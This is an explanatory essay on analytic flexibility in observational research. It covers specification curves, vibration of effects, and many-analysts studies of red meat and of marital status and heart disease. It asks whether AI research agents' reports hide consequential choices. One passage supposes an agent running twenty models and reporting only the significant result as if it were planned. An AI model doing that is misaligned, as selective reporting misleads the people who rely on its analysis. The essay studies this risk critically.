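# Do Many-Analysts and Specification-Curve Studies Show That AI Research Agents' Results Will Depend on Unreported Choices?

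## How one dataset and one question can give many answers

Analytic flexibility is the freedom to answer the same question from the same data in more than one defensible way. An analyst working with patient records has to decide whom to exclude, how to code the disease, what to hold constant and which statistical model to fit, and theory rarely settles every choice. These choices can change the conclusion. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) describes two articles in the journal *Surgery* that used one dataset to ask whether a retrieval bag reduces infections after keyhole removal of the appendix. The two teams differed over exclusions, outcome measures and covariates (the other patient characteristics taken into account). One team reported that the bag reduced infections, and the other reported that it did not.

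AI research agents now do this kind of work too. They are language models that use tools to explore data, write and run code, and report a conclusion without human steps in between. The fact that human experts disagree when given the same data is not enough to show that agents will too, or that readers of an agent's report won't know which choices made the difference. Those conclusions also depend on facts about agents that studies of humans can't supply.

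### One question, 2,304 analyses

Take an invented example. A cohort study, which follows a group of people over time and records who falls ill, has enrolled 40,000 working adults and tracked them for ten years. The question is whether regular night work raises the risk of type 2 diabetes. Every analyst drops people who already had diabetes at the start and adjusts for age and sex. That leaves the following open:

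| Choice | Options | Running count |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition | the participant's own report of a diagnosis; a prescription for a glucose-lowering drug; either one | 3 |
| Further exclusions | none; people diagnosed in the first two years; people who switched between day and night work; both groups | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Optional covariates | smoking, alcohol, income, exercise, sleep and body weight, each in or out | 12 × 2⁶ = 768 |
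| Model | Cox, Poisson or logistic regression | 768 × 3 = 2,304 |

Each row in the table is a fork, a point where the analyst must choose one of several options. A specification consists of one choice from every row.

Analysts control for covariates to remove confounding. For example, night workers may smoke more than day workers, and smoking raises the risk of diabetes, so analysts who ignored smoking would attribute some of the diabetes it caused to night work. The covariates that an analysis controls for are its adjustment set. Six optional covariates give 64 possible adjustment sets, because each can be included or left out.

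When the data record the date on which each person fell ill, researchers usually use a Cox model, which yields a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people still free of diabetes develop it at a given moment. The model writes it as H(t) = H₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ), where H₀(t) is a baseline hazard and each x is a characteristic of the person. If x₁ is 1 for night workers and 0 for day workers, exp(b₁) is the hazard ratio, which is the hazard of night workers divided by that of day workers who match them on every other covariate in the model. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.16 means a rate 16% higher. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, call it the most common effect measure for outcomes of this kind. The hazard ratio compares instantaneous rates, as *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (2025)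 points out, but people often misread it as a ratio of risks, which would compare the share of each group that is ill after a set period, such as ten years.

Logistic regression on the same people gives an odds ratio for having developed diabetes by year ten, and Poisson regression gives a ratio of average rates over the period. The three numbers are close when few people develop the disease but can differ more when many do, even if no one has made a mistake, because they are different quantities.

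This is why methodologists want analysts to first name the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, stated without reference to the statistical model. *Causal clarity in statistical software* (2025) recommends deciding on it before the analysis begins. For night work, the estimand might be the share of these adults who would develop diabetes within ten years if all of them worked nights, minus the share who would if none did.

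If night work makes people gain weight, and the added weight leads to diabetes, then adjusting for body weight removes part of the effect of night work on diabetes. An analyst who wants the total effect should leave body weight out, which reduces the 2,304 specifications to 1,152. Any such count depends on which choices are arbitrary and which have one option that is better justified than the rest. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) examine this distinction in *A traveler's guide to the multiverse*.

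Even when there are many possible analyses, counting them doesn't show how widely their results will vary. Aczel and colleagues draw an analysis with four two-way choices, which give 16 paths. In one version of their diagram, all 16 paths lead to the same conclusion, and in the other they lead to different conclusions.

### Forking paths and p-hacking

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the decisions that researchers make while collecting and analysing data "researcher degrees of freedom". A test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of studies where no effect exists. In 15,000 simulated samples with no effect, a researcher who ran the test three ways (without a covariate, with gender as a covariate, and with an interaction between gender and treatment) and counted any significant result as a finding had a false positive rate of 11.7%.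 Adding a choice of outcome measures, the option to recruit more people and the option to drop an experimental condition raised the rate to 60.7%. They also used such freedoms in a study of real undergraduates to produce an apparent finding that listening to a Beatles song made people nearly a year and a half younger.

Simmons and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about the right decision and the wish for a significant result, and explicitly not to malice. Still, they simulated selective reporting, in which researchers run several analyses and publish the one that gave a significant result.

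Plenty of researchers can honestly reply that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, answered that this is no defence. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analytic choices, and distinguish four procedures:

- T(y): a single fixed test, with nothing to choose.
- T(y; φ): a test whose choices the researcher fixed before seeing the data.
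- T(y; φ(y)): one test only, but with choices that would have been different had the data come out differently.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): many tests, of which the researcher reports the best.

In the garden of forking paths, an analyst runs a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but the analytic choices φ depend on the data y. In the night-work study, an analyst notices a cluster of diagnoses in the first two years, reasons that these people were probably ill already, and drops them. Without the cluster, the same analyst would have kept everyone. Both decisions are sensible and the analyst fitted only one model, but the p-value is still wrong. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, so it depends on what the whole procedure would have produced on other data, and that procedure includes a decision about whom to drop that would have been different without the cluster.

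Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, reserve the term "p-hacking" for choices an analyst makes deliberately to reach significance, and describe researcher degrees of freedom as legitimate micro-decisions. Preregistration, or filing the analysis plan before seeing the data, guards against p-hacking and, if the plan is detailed enough, against forking. But as Kowall and colleagues also point out, the plan is itself one defensible choice among many, and another team would have filed a different one. Many-analysts studies can detect how results depend on such choices even when nobody has a motive to cheat and nobody adapts the analysis to the data.

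### Mapping the options and sampling the analysts

Researchers study the spread of answers in two ways. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced specification curve analysis, in which one team runs all the specifications it considers reasonable and displays the estimates in order of size. This shows how results vary across the choices analysts could make. In a many-analysts study, organisers give independent analysts the same dataset and question and compare their results, which provides a sample of the choices analysts actually make.

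A specification curve and a many-analysts study can give different results for the same data. The curve includes each of the 2,304 night-work specifications once, and half of them leave out smoking. If nearly every epidemiologist would adjust for smoking, hardly anyone would publish the analyses in that half, and a dramatic estimate there would matter little in practice. Thirty human teams with one main analysis each could cover at most 30 of the specifications, and they would mostly choose the popular ones. They would also introduce variation that the curve lacks, such as coding mistakes, their own interpretations of the question, or an exclusion rule that nobody else thought of.

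A specification curve also depends on who chose the specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers disagree about which specifications are valid, so each would choose a different set. A wide curve is therefore good evidence that the data allow different answers, but a many-analysts study is needed to show how often analysts would reach them.

### Measuring the spread

Suppose nine teams analyse the night-work data and report hazard ratios of 0.94, 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.10, 1.13, 1.16, 1.21 and 1.62. The range, 0.94 to 1.62, depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the estimates, is 1.05 to 1.16. It would stay the same if the last team fixed a bug and its estimate fell from 1.62 to 1.25.

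Many studies also give the share of teams that reach a conclusion. If every team's estimate has a standard error of 0.07 on the logarithmic scale, only estimates above about 1.15 differ significantly from 1, so three of the nine teams report that night work raises the risk. This share is the easiest figure to quote but also the crudest, because it separates teams with almost the same result. The team with 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.33) counts towards it, and the team with 1.13 (0.99 to 1.30) does not.

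In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) treat the spread in estimates across researchers as a separate kind of uncertainty. While a standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, their nonstandard error describes how much it varies from researcher to researcher. It would be zero if all researchers chose the same analysis path. They define it as the interquartile range of the estimates because a few extreme values can greatly inflate a standard deviation.

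The two kinds of error combine by adding their variances. On the log scale, the middle half of the nine teams' estimates spans 0.10. The interquartile range of a bell-shaped distribution is 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviation across teams is about 0.07, the same as the sampling error. The combined standard deviation is the square root of 0.07² + 0.07², or about 0.10. A reader who has only the one team's estimate of 1.16, and wants to allow for what other teams would have done, should widen the interval from 1.01–1.33 to 0.96–1.41. The wider interval includes 1, so the result is no longer significant.

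Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, measure how much the choice of analysis adds to uncertainty with a factor H = √((σ² + τ²)/σ²), where σ² is the sampling variance and τ² the variance that different analyses add. When the two are equal, H is 1.41. For five hypotheses from three many-analysts papers, they estimated values between 1.72 and 12.69, with a median of 4.08. These estimates are shaky, since removing two outliers cut the largest to 2.72, and critics hold that vaguely worded questions inflate the variation in such studies. Widening an analysis's confidence interval by H makes sense if the other teams' analyses were equally well justified. If some of them were simply wrong, it is better to correct them.

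The figure of 0.10 is the uncertainty of one team's estimate, not the scatter among the nine estimates, because all nine teams have the same 40,000 people. If by bad luck the cohort recruited unusually many night workers who were going to develop diabetes anyway, every team's estimate is too high. Menkveld and colleagues write each estimate as eⱼ + εⱼ, the value that researcher j's chosen path would give on average plus a sampling error, and they expect the sampling errors to correlate positively across researchers. The errors are not identical, since exclusions and outcome definitions change which people and events count. If they were, the scatter among teams would come from their choices alone, and averaging over more analysts, human or AI, would reduce only that part of the uncertainty and leave the shared sampling error unchanged. The average of the nine estimates would then have an uncertainty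 of √(0.0049 + 0.0049/9), or about 0.074, compared with 0.033 if each team had its own cohort.

### What an AI research agent does in a run

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), an agent starts with a dataset, a hypothesis and a description of the quantity to estimate. It has a Python session, a command line and a file editor. Agents of this type typically print a few rows, check for missing values, fit a model, read the output and revise the code over several rounds. The agent produces analysis code and a written report. Bertran and colleagues capped the process at 250 messages or 60 minutes, and nobody intervened. A run is one complete, independent execution of this process.

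Two runs with identical instructions can diverge because a language model draws each word or part of a word at random from a probability distribution. Lowering a setting called the sampling temperature makes the model more likely to pick the most probable option. If the decision to adjust for income were a single draw, with a 0.6 probability of adjusting at a temperature of 1, that probability would rise to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and to almost 1 at temperatures close to zero. Bertran and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.0 so that chance would make the analyses more diverse. Some of the variety among their runs may therefore come from a setting that another user could lower.

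The order in which an agent explores the data can then amplify small differences. An agent that happens to plot diagnoses by year early on will have the cluster from the first two years in its context, and may exclude those people. Another that starts with the smoking data may never make that plot. This is another case of T(y; φ(y)), in which the features of the data that the agent sees depend on chance.

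### Three premises

The prediction about agents is that someone who reruns an agent on the same data and the same question will often get a different answer, for reasons that the report does not disclose. It needs three premises:

1. The question leaves open choices that change the answer.
2. Different runs choose differently.
3. The reports do not disclose those choices.

Human studies can support the premise about open choices. If dropping the early diagnoses moves the hazard ratio, it does so whether a human or an agent drops them, because the effect is a property of the data. A wide specification curve, or disagreement among human teams that traces back to identifiable decisions, is therefore good evidence that an agent with the same task faces choices that affect the result. The evidence is weaker if the agent gets tighter instructions than the humans had, or if it analyzes the data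 in ways no human would. Bertran and colleagues leave open how much the human and machine analyses overlap.

Testing whether agents make different choices from run to run requires running them repeatedly. Human analysts differ in their teachers, disciplines and habits, but a hundred runs of one model share the same training and might all settle on the same textbook specification. The answer would still depend on that choice, but a reader could easily mistake the agreement between runs for robustness. The runs might equally vary more than human analysts do. The human studies give no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

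Whether agents disclose their choices also has to be tested on agents, although human researchers' poor record of disclosure makes the worry reasonable. Roettger, Askelund and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency in epidemiological analyses of cohort data*, reviewed 733 empirical papers that used one large Norwegian cohort of parents and children. Three reported preregistering any part of the analysis, and 31 reported sharing code or step-by-step instructions. These counts are indirect evidence about hidden choices, since a good methods section can state a choice without any code. When an agent's run leaves its code behind, a reader can check for hidden choices directly by comparing the code with the report line by line. A choice that appears in the code but not in the report is a silent decision, and we can't estimate from human publication habits how many of these an agent will make.

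## Red meat and mortality: 1,208 analyses of one health survey

Cohort studies and dietary guidelines disagree about whether people who eat more unprocessed red meat die sooner. A group led by Dena Zeraatkar, a research methodologist at McMaster University in Canada, chose this question to try out specification curve analysis in nutrition research. In *Interpreting the results of observational studies in the context of variation*, Zeraatkar, Wang and Patel used data from 2007 to 2014 on 10,661 participants in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey. They linked the data to death records and estimated the association between red meat and death from any cause in 1,208 ways. The full study appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 2024.

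### From 15 publications to 1,208 specifications

The team took its options from a systematic review of 15 publications on 24 cohorts, recording how the data had been analysed in each. Mandrola, a practising cardiologist, counts 70 distinct methods among them in the commentary *The Definitive Analysis of Observational Studies*. The methods differed in the statistical model, in the covariates and in whether red meat was entered as an amount or as a category of intake. Combining every option with every other gave about 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) specifications. Having 47 covariates that can each be included or left out, and 72 ways of making the remaining choices, is enough to produce that many.

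No computer could fit every possible model, so the team sampled. Dinerstein, in *Red Meat Revelations*, lists the covariates included in every model as age, sex, smoking, total energy intake, year and four items of reproductive history. The optional ones included education, alcohol, exercise, body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), existing illnesses and other parts of the diet. The team drew a few random sets of these optional covariates and combined each set with the other choices, which produced 1,440 specifications. Mandrola puts the number of random sets at 10 in one account of the study and at 20 in another, in The Hospitalist.

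Either way, the curve includes only a small share of the possible covariate sets. With 20 sets, each appears in 72 specifications, and those 72 estimates will tend to be similar. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest drawing a few thousand whole specifications at random when the full list is too long. Drawing whole specifications would have covered more than a thousand covariate sets in the same computing time.

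The team then discarded 232 of the 1,440 analyses because their confidence intervals were implausibly wide. The rule is defensible, since a model with too many covariates for the number of deaths gives erratic estimates. But it is also an analytic choice that depends on the results. Erratic estimates are often far from the centre, so the rule probably narrowed the final range.

### The estimates

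The systematic review had already shown how much the published hazard ratios differed. The table compares them with the NHANES results, using figures from The Hospitalist.

| | Published estimates, many cohorts | 1,208 analyses of NHANES |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest hazard ratio | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Middle half | 1.02 to 1.23 | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| Median | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| Highest hazard ratio | 2.31 | 1.75 |

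In NHANES, 64% of the estimates fell below 1, which would mean that people who ate more red meat died at a lower rate. Nearly half lay between 0.90 and 1.10. Only 48 of the 1,208 (4%) differed significantly from 1. Of those, 40 linked red meat to lower mortality and eight to higher. Mandrola remarks that an advocate of red meat and an advocate of vegetarianism could each have published a significant result from this survey.

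The highest published estimate is 3.7 times the lowest. In NHANES the highest is 3.4 times the lowest, even though every analysis used the same survey. Zeraatkar and colleagues conclude that differences in method may explain the inconsistency of the literature. They are right to say only "may", because the range grows with the number of analyses, and 1,208 is far more than 15 publications could contain. Some of the estimates also measure different things, since a hazard ratio for each extra portion of meat is not comparable with one for the heaviest eaters against the lightest. Differences in method also don't fully explain why the published median is 1.14 while the NHANES median is below 1. Three quarters of the NHANES estimates are below 1.05, so switching methods within NHANES would rarely produce a figure as high as 1.14. Something else must contribute to that gap, such as differences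 between the populations, better measurement of diet in some cohorts, or selective publication.

### Testing the whole curve at once

If red meat had no association with mortality, each specification would still have about a 5% chance of a significant result, so an average of 60 of the 1,208 would be significant. The team found 48. Similarity between specifications doesn't change that average, but it does change how widely the count varies around it. If all 1,208 were the same regression, 19 samples in 20 would give no significant results and the twentieth would give 1,208. Real specifications overlap less than that but are far from independent, so a count of 48 doesn't mean what it would in 1,208 separate experiments. The split of 40 to eight is also much less remarkable than it would be in 48 coin tosses, because the analyses use the same people.

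Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, solve this by working out what curves look like when there is no effect. For an experiment, the test runs as follows:

1. Summarise the real curve in one number, such as the median estimate or the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction.
2. Shuffle the column that records who received which treatment. This breaks any link between treatment and outcome and leaves everything else in the data as it was.
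3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and compute the same summary number.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose number is at least as extreme as the real one.

Shuffling would work less well for red meat, because people who eat a lot of it may also smoke more or exercise less, and shuffling would destroy those links along with any effect on mortality. *Specification curve analysis* therefore has a second procedure for data without random assignment. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to the software package specr, describes it as forcing the null on the data. For a measured outcome y, such as blood pressure, the analyst estimates the effect b of the exposure x in each specification and computes y* = y − bx. The estimated effect of x on y* is then exactly zero, while x keeps its correlations with the covariates.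 The analyst then repeatedly draws participants at random with replacement and refits all the specifications to see how much the curve varies by chance alone.

Simonsohn and colleagues applied the shuffling test to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 gave an estimate in the predicted direction. This share was not statistically significant (p = 0.156), because specifications that use the same storms mostly give estimates in the same direction even when the names are shuffled. Only 37 estimates were significant, and 425 of 500 shuffled datasets had at least that many. The test did find evidence of an effect in a field experiment that sent out fictitious job applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, and the effect was significant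 in 85 of them, which shuffled data almost never matched (p < 0.002).

The resampling also protects against models whose p-values are wrong. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated data in which no effect existed but the outcome broke the assumptions of Poisson regression. Individual Poisson models gave a significant result more than 40% of the time, while the joint tests built from those models did so about 5% of the time, which is the correct rate.

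Mandrola reports that all the joint p-values for red meat were high, so the NHANES data give no reason to reject the hypothesis that the association is zero in every specification. This does not show that red meat is harmless. If the true hazard ratio were 1.05 and the typical standard error were 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, about 6% of samples would give a significant result, barely more than the 5% expected with no effect. NHANES also asked people about their diet at only one point in time, which is why Dinerstein treats the study as a proof of concept for the method and not as a conclusion about meat. A rejection would not have established harm either, because all 1,208 models could be wrong in the same direction if they lacked the same confounder.

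### Vibration of effects

Epidemiologists had been studying how model choice affects results under the name "vibration of effects". Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, proposed the vibration ratio, which divides the largest estimate of an association by the smallest across different analyses. Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015), in *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification*, turned the idea into a procedure and applied it to 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables in NHANES. They estimated each variable's association with death from any cause in Cox models that included every possible subset of 13 optional covariates. This gave 2¹³ = 8,192 models per variable and 3.4 million in all.

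For 31% of the 417 variables, the 1st and 99th percentile estimates across the 8,192 models pointed in opposite directions. Patel and colleagues call this a Janus effect, after the two-faced Roman god. For example, α-tocopherol, a form of vitamin E, was associated with a higher risk of death in some models and a lower risk in others.

A variable shows a Janus effect even if only about 1% of its 8,192 models, or roughly 82, give estimates in the opposite direction from the rest. Hazard ratios as close as 0.99 and 1.01 would qualify, and a variable with no relation to mortality will often produce both. The figure therefore doesn't mean that analysts could have published contradictory significant findings for a third of these variables. The other 69% of variables kept the same direction across nearly all the covariate sets.

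*Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery* extended the approach with a tool that fits millions of models and, when their results conflict, looks for the covariates responsible. It covered 44 widely reported relationships, such as the one between carrots and eyesight. In 77% of them, more than 5% of the models gave the opposite direction from the rest. People already believed in these associations, which makes the result more troubling than the 31%, although 5% is a low threshold.

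### Model choice compared with other sources of error

Klau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty*, put model choice on the same scale as two other reasons for unstable results. They used NHANES again, with 30 exposures and death from any cause as the outcome:

- For model choice, they fitted the 8,192 covariate subsets, with age and sex in every model.
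- For sampling, they fitted one model with all 15 covariates to 1,000 random halves of the data.
- For measurement, they refitted that model 1,000 times after adding random errors to the exposure and to most covariates, with error sizes taken from the literature.

In each case they divided the 99th percentile of the hazard ratios by the 1st. Using halves of the data gives about the right amount of sampling error. If the estimate from the full sample of n people has a variance of σ²/n, estimates from random subsets of m people scatter around it with a variance of σ²(1/m − 1/n), which is also σ²/n when m = n/2.

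Klau and colleagues found that measurement error moved the estimates more than model choice did for 27 of the 30 exposures, and more than sampling did for 12. They show four exposures in detail. For diabetes, heart disease and thigh circumference, every one of the 8,192 models gave a significant association with mortality. For HDL cholesterol, significance depended on which covariates the model included. The measurement figures are rougher than the others because there was little research on how accurately surveys record these variables, so the researchers had to apply average values to many of them.

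As datasets grow, model choice and measurement error account for a larger share of the uncertainty. Klau and colleagues simulated samples of 500 to 200,000 people with the same correlations as NHANES. Sampling error almost vanished in the largest samples. The variation from model choice and from measurement error shrank too, but at 200,000 people the ratio of high to low estimates was still above 1.1 for diabetes, heart disease and thigh circumference. An analyst with a very large health database will therefore report a narrow confidence interval that leaves out most of the remaining uncertainty. Rerunning the analysis with other covariates can reveal the uncertainty from model choice, but not from measurement error, because each rerun uses the same faulty measurements.

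### Which specifications are defensible

All of these counts treat the listed options as interchangeable. Del Giudice and Gangestad object that the options often are not, because two of them may measure different things, estimate different effects, or differ in precision.

Some analytic choices change which effect is estimated. Klau and colleagues obtained 8,192 estimates for thigh circumference, which fell into two separate clusters, one from models that included BMI and one from models that did not. With BMI in the model, the hazard ratio compares people of the same BMI who have thicker or thinner thighs. Without it, the hazard ratio also compares heavier people with lighter ones. Pooling these two effects makes the data look more ambiguous than they are.

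The red meat curve has the same problem. Its optional covariates included BMI and existing illnesses. If red meat shortens life by causing weight gain or heart disease, adjusting for either removes part of the effect, as adjusting for body weight did in the night-work example. Some specifications also covered only one sex or age group, and a hazard ratio for women can differ from one for everybody without either being wrong. The team listed as a limitation that its specifications may address slightly different questions. It also removed the 232 analyses with very wide intervals, in effect deciding that options of very unequal precision do not belong on one curve.

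A few such mistakes can distort a whole curve because the options multiply. Suppose that four of the 13 covariates in the vibration-of-effects models are confounders that any competent analyst would include. Only one in 16 models contains all four, or 512 of the 8,192. The other 94% are models that nobody should fit, and they largely determine the median and the percentiles. They might create a Janus effect even though the sound models all agree, or hide a real association among biased estimates. For this reason, the developers of specr long declined to add the joint test to their software. According to *Inference with specification curve analysis*, they added it only after frequent requests and still worry that people will misuse it.

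Klau and colleagues reply that experts have trouble agreeing on which covariates are indispensable, and they point to evidence that most observational studies leave out the majority of the covariates that theory says they should include. This is a good reason to try all the subsets if the aim is to see what the literature might contain. But it is weak evidence that all the subsets estimate the effect equally well, because leaving out a covariate that theory calls for is still a flaw when most studies do it.

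Simonsohn and colleagues intended each researcher to list only the specifications he or she considers valid and not redundant. A panel beneath the curve shows which decisions produced each estimate. Two researchers can then compare their lists to see whether they disagree about theory or merely picked different results from similar lists. In the hurricane dispute, some critics said that the original analysis should have left out storms with more than 100 deaths, and others said that it had mishandled property damage. Nobody had to settle these objections, because the curve showed that even with the original storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the result non-significant.

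The design of the red meat study also answers part of the objection. Every model adjusted for smoking, so the curve contains none of the analyses that most epidemiologists would reject at once. Every option came from a peer-reviewed paper, but nearly all the combinations were new. The team found 70 published methods and recombined their options into 10 quadrillion possible analyses. A covariate that makes sense in one paper may do so only because of the other covariates in that paper's model.

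Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions into those where the options are equivalent in principle, those where they are not, and those where it is uncertain. For the uncertain ones, they recommend running the many analyses in an openly exploratory way. Simonsohn and colleagues do something similar with their lower panel, but disagreement remains over how common the uncertain and equivalent cases are. Mandrola reports in The Hospitalist that Zeraatkar told him the main barrier to the method is researchers' entrenched belief in a single best way to analyse data. That belief is correct for some decisions, such as whether to adjust for a consequence of the exposure when estimating its total effect. The range of 0.51 to 1.75 is therefore wider than the range of defensible answers to one well-defined question about red meat, but nobody will know by how much until someone sorts the specifications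 by estimand.

### From a curve to an agent

An AI research agent given the NHANES file and the question about red meat would face the same choices. Whether those choices change the answer depends on whether the answer is the size of the hazard ratio or its statistical significance. Hazard ratios as different as 0.83 and 1.05 both fall in the middle half of the curve, but 96% of the specifications would find no statistically significant association. For diabetes and mortality, none of the 8,192 covariate sets changes the conclusion. Open choices therefore change the answer to only some questions, and one has to check whether they do for the question at hand.

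The curve also gives a rough range for the answers an agent could reach. The range is rough because the team sampled few covariate sets, and because an agent could make a coding error or think of an option that no published paper used. The curve doesn't show how often agents would reach each answer, because that depends on how they choose specifications. Runs that all chose the same one would get the same hazard ratio, while runs that chose at random from the 1,208 would find a significant association about 4% of the time.

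The odds would change again if an agent tried several specifications within a run. An agent that fitted 20 of the 1,208 at random would have a 56% chance of finding at least one significant result. It would have about a 49% chance of finding a significant result in which red meat appears protective, and about a 13% chance of finding one in which it appears harmful. Fitting 20 Cox models takes an agent very little time, and a report of only the significant one would look like a single planned analysis.

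We can learn how often analysts choose each specification only by observing them at work. Researchers have begun to build specification curves from the logs of AI agents' runs. For human analysts, there are studies like that of Kowall and colleagues, in which sixteen teams of epidemiologists analysed the same data on marital status and heart disease.

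## Marital status and heart disease: sixteen teams of epidemiologists

Kowall and colleagues looked at which answers experts would choose, whereas the red meat curve showed which answers a single survey could give. Two researchers at the University Hospital in Essen invited 28 professors of biometry, epidemiology or public health, nearly all in Germany, to analyse one dataset or nominate someone on their staff to do it. They offered co-authorship and €3,000 for a full, well-documented analysis. Fourteen groups took part, and researchers at the Essen institute independently contributed two more analyses.

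"Teams of epidemiologists" is a loose description, because twelve of the 16 groups had only one member and only six of the 24 analysts were epidemiologists. Another twelve were mathematicians or statisticians. Eighteen of the analysts had a doctorate or a professorship, so a lack of training probably doesn't explain why they disagreed.

### The question and the data

The organisers asked, "Does marital status influence the incidence of cardiovascular disease?" They told the teams to compare people who had never married with married people living with their partner. They defined cardiovascular disease as a stroke, a heart attack or any other heart problem, including heart failure. They chose "influence" to signal a causal question. "Incidence" means new cases over a period, and they expected the word to lead every team to follow people over time.

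The data came from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which has interviewed about 140,000 people aged 50 and over in 28 European countries and Israel. SHARE is a panel study that re-interviews the same people about every two years. It began in 2004 and recruited new participants at several later rounds, or waves, to replace dropouts. The groups could use six waves, the last from 2017. Each group had to submit an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a brief comment and its full code. The analysts had not chosen the topic, and their co-authorship did not depend on what they found, so they had little motive to prefer one result.

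### Sixteen analyses, no two alike

The estimates ranged from 0.72 to 1.31, where a figure above 1 means more disease among the never-married. Ten teams ran strictly longitudinal analyses, which follow people forward from an interview and count new cases, and their estimates ranged from 0.95 to 1.31. The other six worked wholly or partly cross-sectionally, comparing marital status with illnesses people already had by the interview, and their estimates ranged from 0.72 to 1.02.

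The groups also differed in nearly every other choice. They used 14 different sets of adjustment variables. Two groups adjusted for nothing and two for age and sex only, while the largest set had 11 variables, including body mass index, depression and self-rated health. Eight groups gave no reason for their choice. Three drew directed acyclic graphs, whose arrows show what the analyst believes causes what, but these graphs also differed considerably. Two relied on published papers, one kept the variables that changed its estimate, and one relied on gut feeling. The last group said the question was not causal and so needed no adjustment.

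Some analysts made idiosyncratic exclusions, dropping people who had married before 18, everyone from Israel, or everyone under 55 at recruitment. The under-55 rule alone would remove 22% of the 30,424 people in the first wave. Five teams removed anyone whose marital status changed during the study, five ignored such changes, and most of the rest either stopped following the person at that point or updated the person's status. The smallest dataset had 15,592 observations, and the largest had 336,914 because it included many people once for every wave.

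The groups also reported a mixture of hazard ratios, odds ratios and relative risks. In a commentary on the study, *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025) object that tracing the sources of disagreement requires a common metric. But the mixture can explain only a little of the range. If 15% of married people and 16.5% of never-married people fell ill, the relative risk would be 1.10 and the odds ratio 1.12.

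### Changing one decision at a time

Any two of the 16 analyses differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which decisions mattered. One team therefore took a standard model, Poisson regression starting from the first wave, and varied one part of it at a time.

| What the team varied | Relative risks | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment set (all those the groups had chosen) | 1.10 to 1.16 | 1.05 |
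| Definition of the disease, and whether to drop people whose marital status changed (10 combinations) | 1.10 to 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Cross-sectional or longitudinal analysis | 0.76 to 1.10 | 1.45 |

To compare cross-sectional with longitudinal analysis, the team first ran a cross-sectional analysis of the 22,984 people in the first wave, adjusting for age, sex and education, and found a relative risk of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.88). It then removed the 5,204 people with no later health information. The estimate was still 0.76, so dropouts do not explain the low figure. Finally, the team removed the 2,331 people who already had the disease and counted new cases among the remaining 15,449. The relative risk rose to 1.10 (0.97 to 1.26).

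Chance is unlikely to explain a jump of that size. The cross-sectional analysis counts illnesses before the first interview and the longitudinal one counts illnesses after it, so the two sets of cases do not overlap. If the estimates are treated as independent, they differ by about 3.3 standard errors on the logarithmic scale.

Kowall and colleagues conclude that the precise definitions, the adjustment set and the type of regression model each had only a small influence. That is true of the size of the estimate but less so of its statistical significance. Four of the ten combinations of definitions gave a confidence interval that excluded 1, and they were the only four that counted deaths from heart attack as cases. Relative risks as close as 1.10 and 1.13 fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

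The evidence about regression models comes from five groups that fitted a second type of model to check their main result. In four of them, the estimate barely changed, for example from 0.97 to 0.99. In the fifth, it went from 0.89 to 1.18, but this group had changed more than the model. The analysis that gave 0.89 contained 20,371 cases of disease, and the one that gave 1.18 contained 1,262. The 0.89 estimate is also lower than every strictly longitudinal result in the study, so it belongs with the cross-sectional or partly cross-sectional analyses. Counting old cases probably explains the difference between the two estimates, rather than the choice of regression model.

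Changing one choice at a time also leaves part of the spread unexplained. Among the ten longitudinal analyses, the highest estimate is 1.38 times the lowest. If the adjustment set and the definitions had shifted estimates in the same direction, they would together explain a factor of about 1.18. Chance differences between the samples may also contribute, as may the exclusion rules, which the team did not test, and the decision of seven groups to include people who joined SHARE in later waves, often from countries that were new to the survey. Kowall and colleagues say that running every combination of choices would be ideal but is hardly feasible with a dataset this complex. Their reassuring result covers only changes to individual decisions.

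### How deaths can reverse the answer

Kowall and colleagues suggest that the sign changes because of prevalence-incidence bias, which arises when the exposure affects how long people survive after falling ill. A survey can interview only living people, so if never-married people are more likely to die of a heart attack, fewer of them are left to report one.

In an invented example, 110 of 1,000 never-married people and 100 of 1,000 married people have a heart attack, so the true relative risk is 1.10. Before the interviewers arrive, 51 of the 110 never-married patients and 20 of the 100 married patients die, and nobody else does. The interviewers then find a past heart attack in 59 of 949 never-married people (6.2%) and 80 of 980 married people (8.2%), a ratio of 0.76. Marriage appears to raise the risk of a heart attack because married patients were more likely to survive until the interview.

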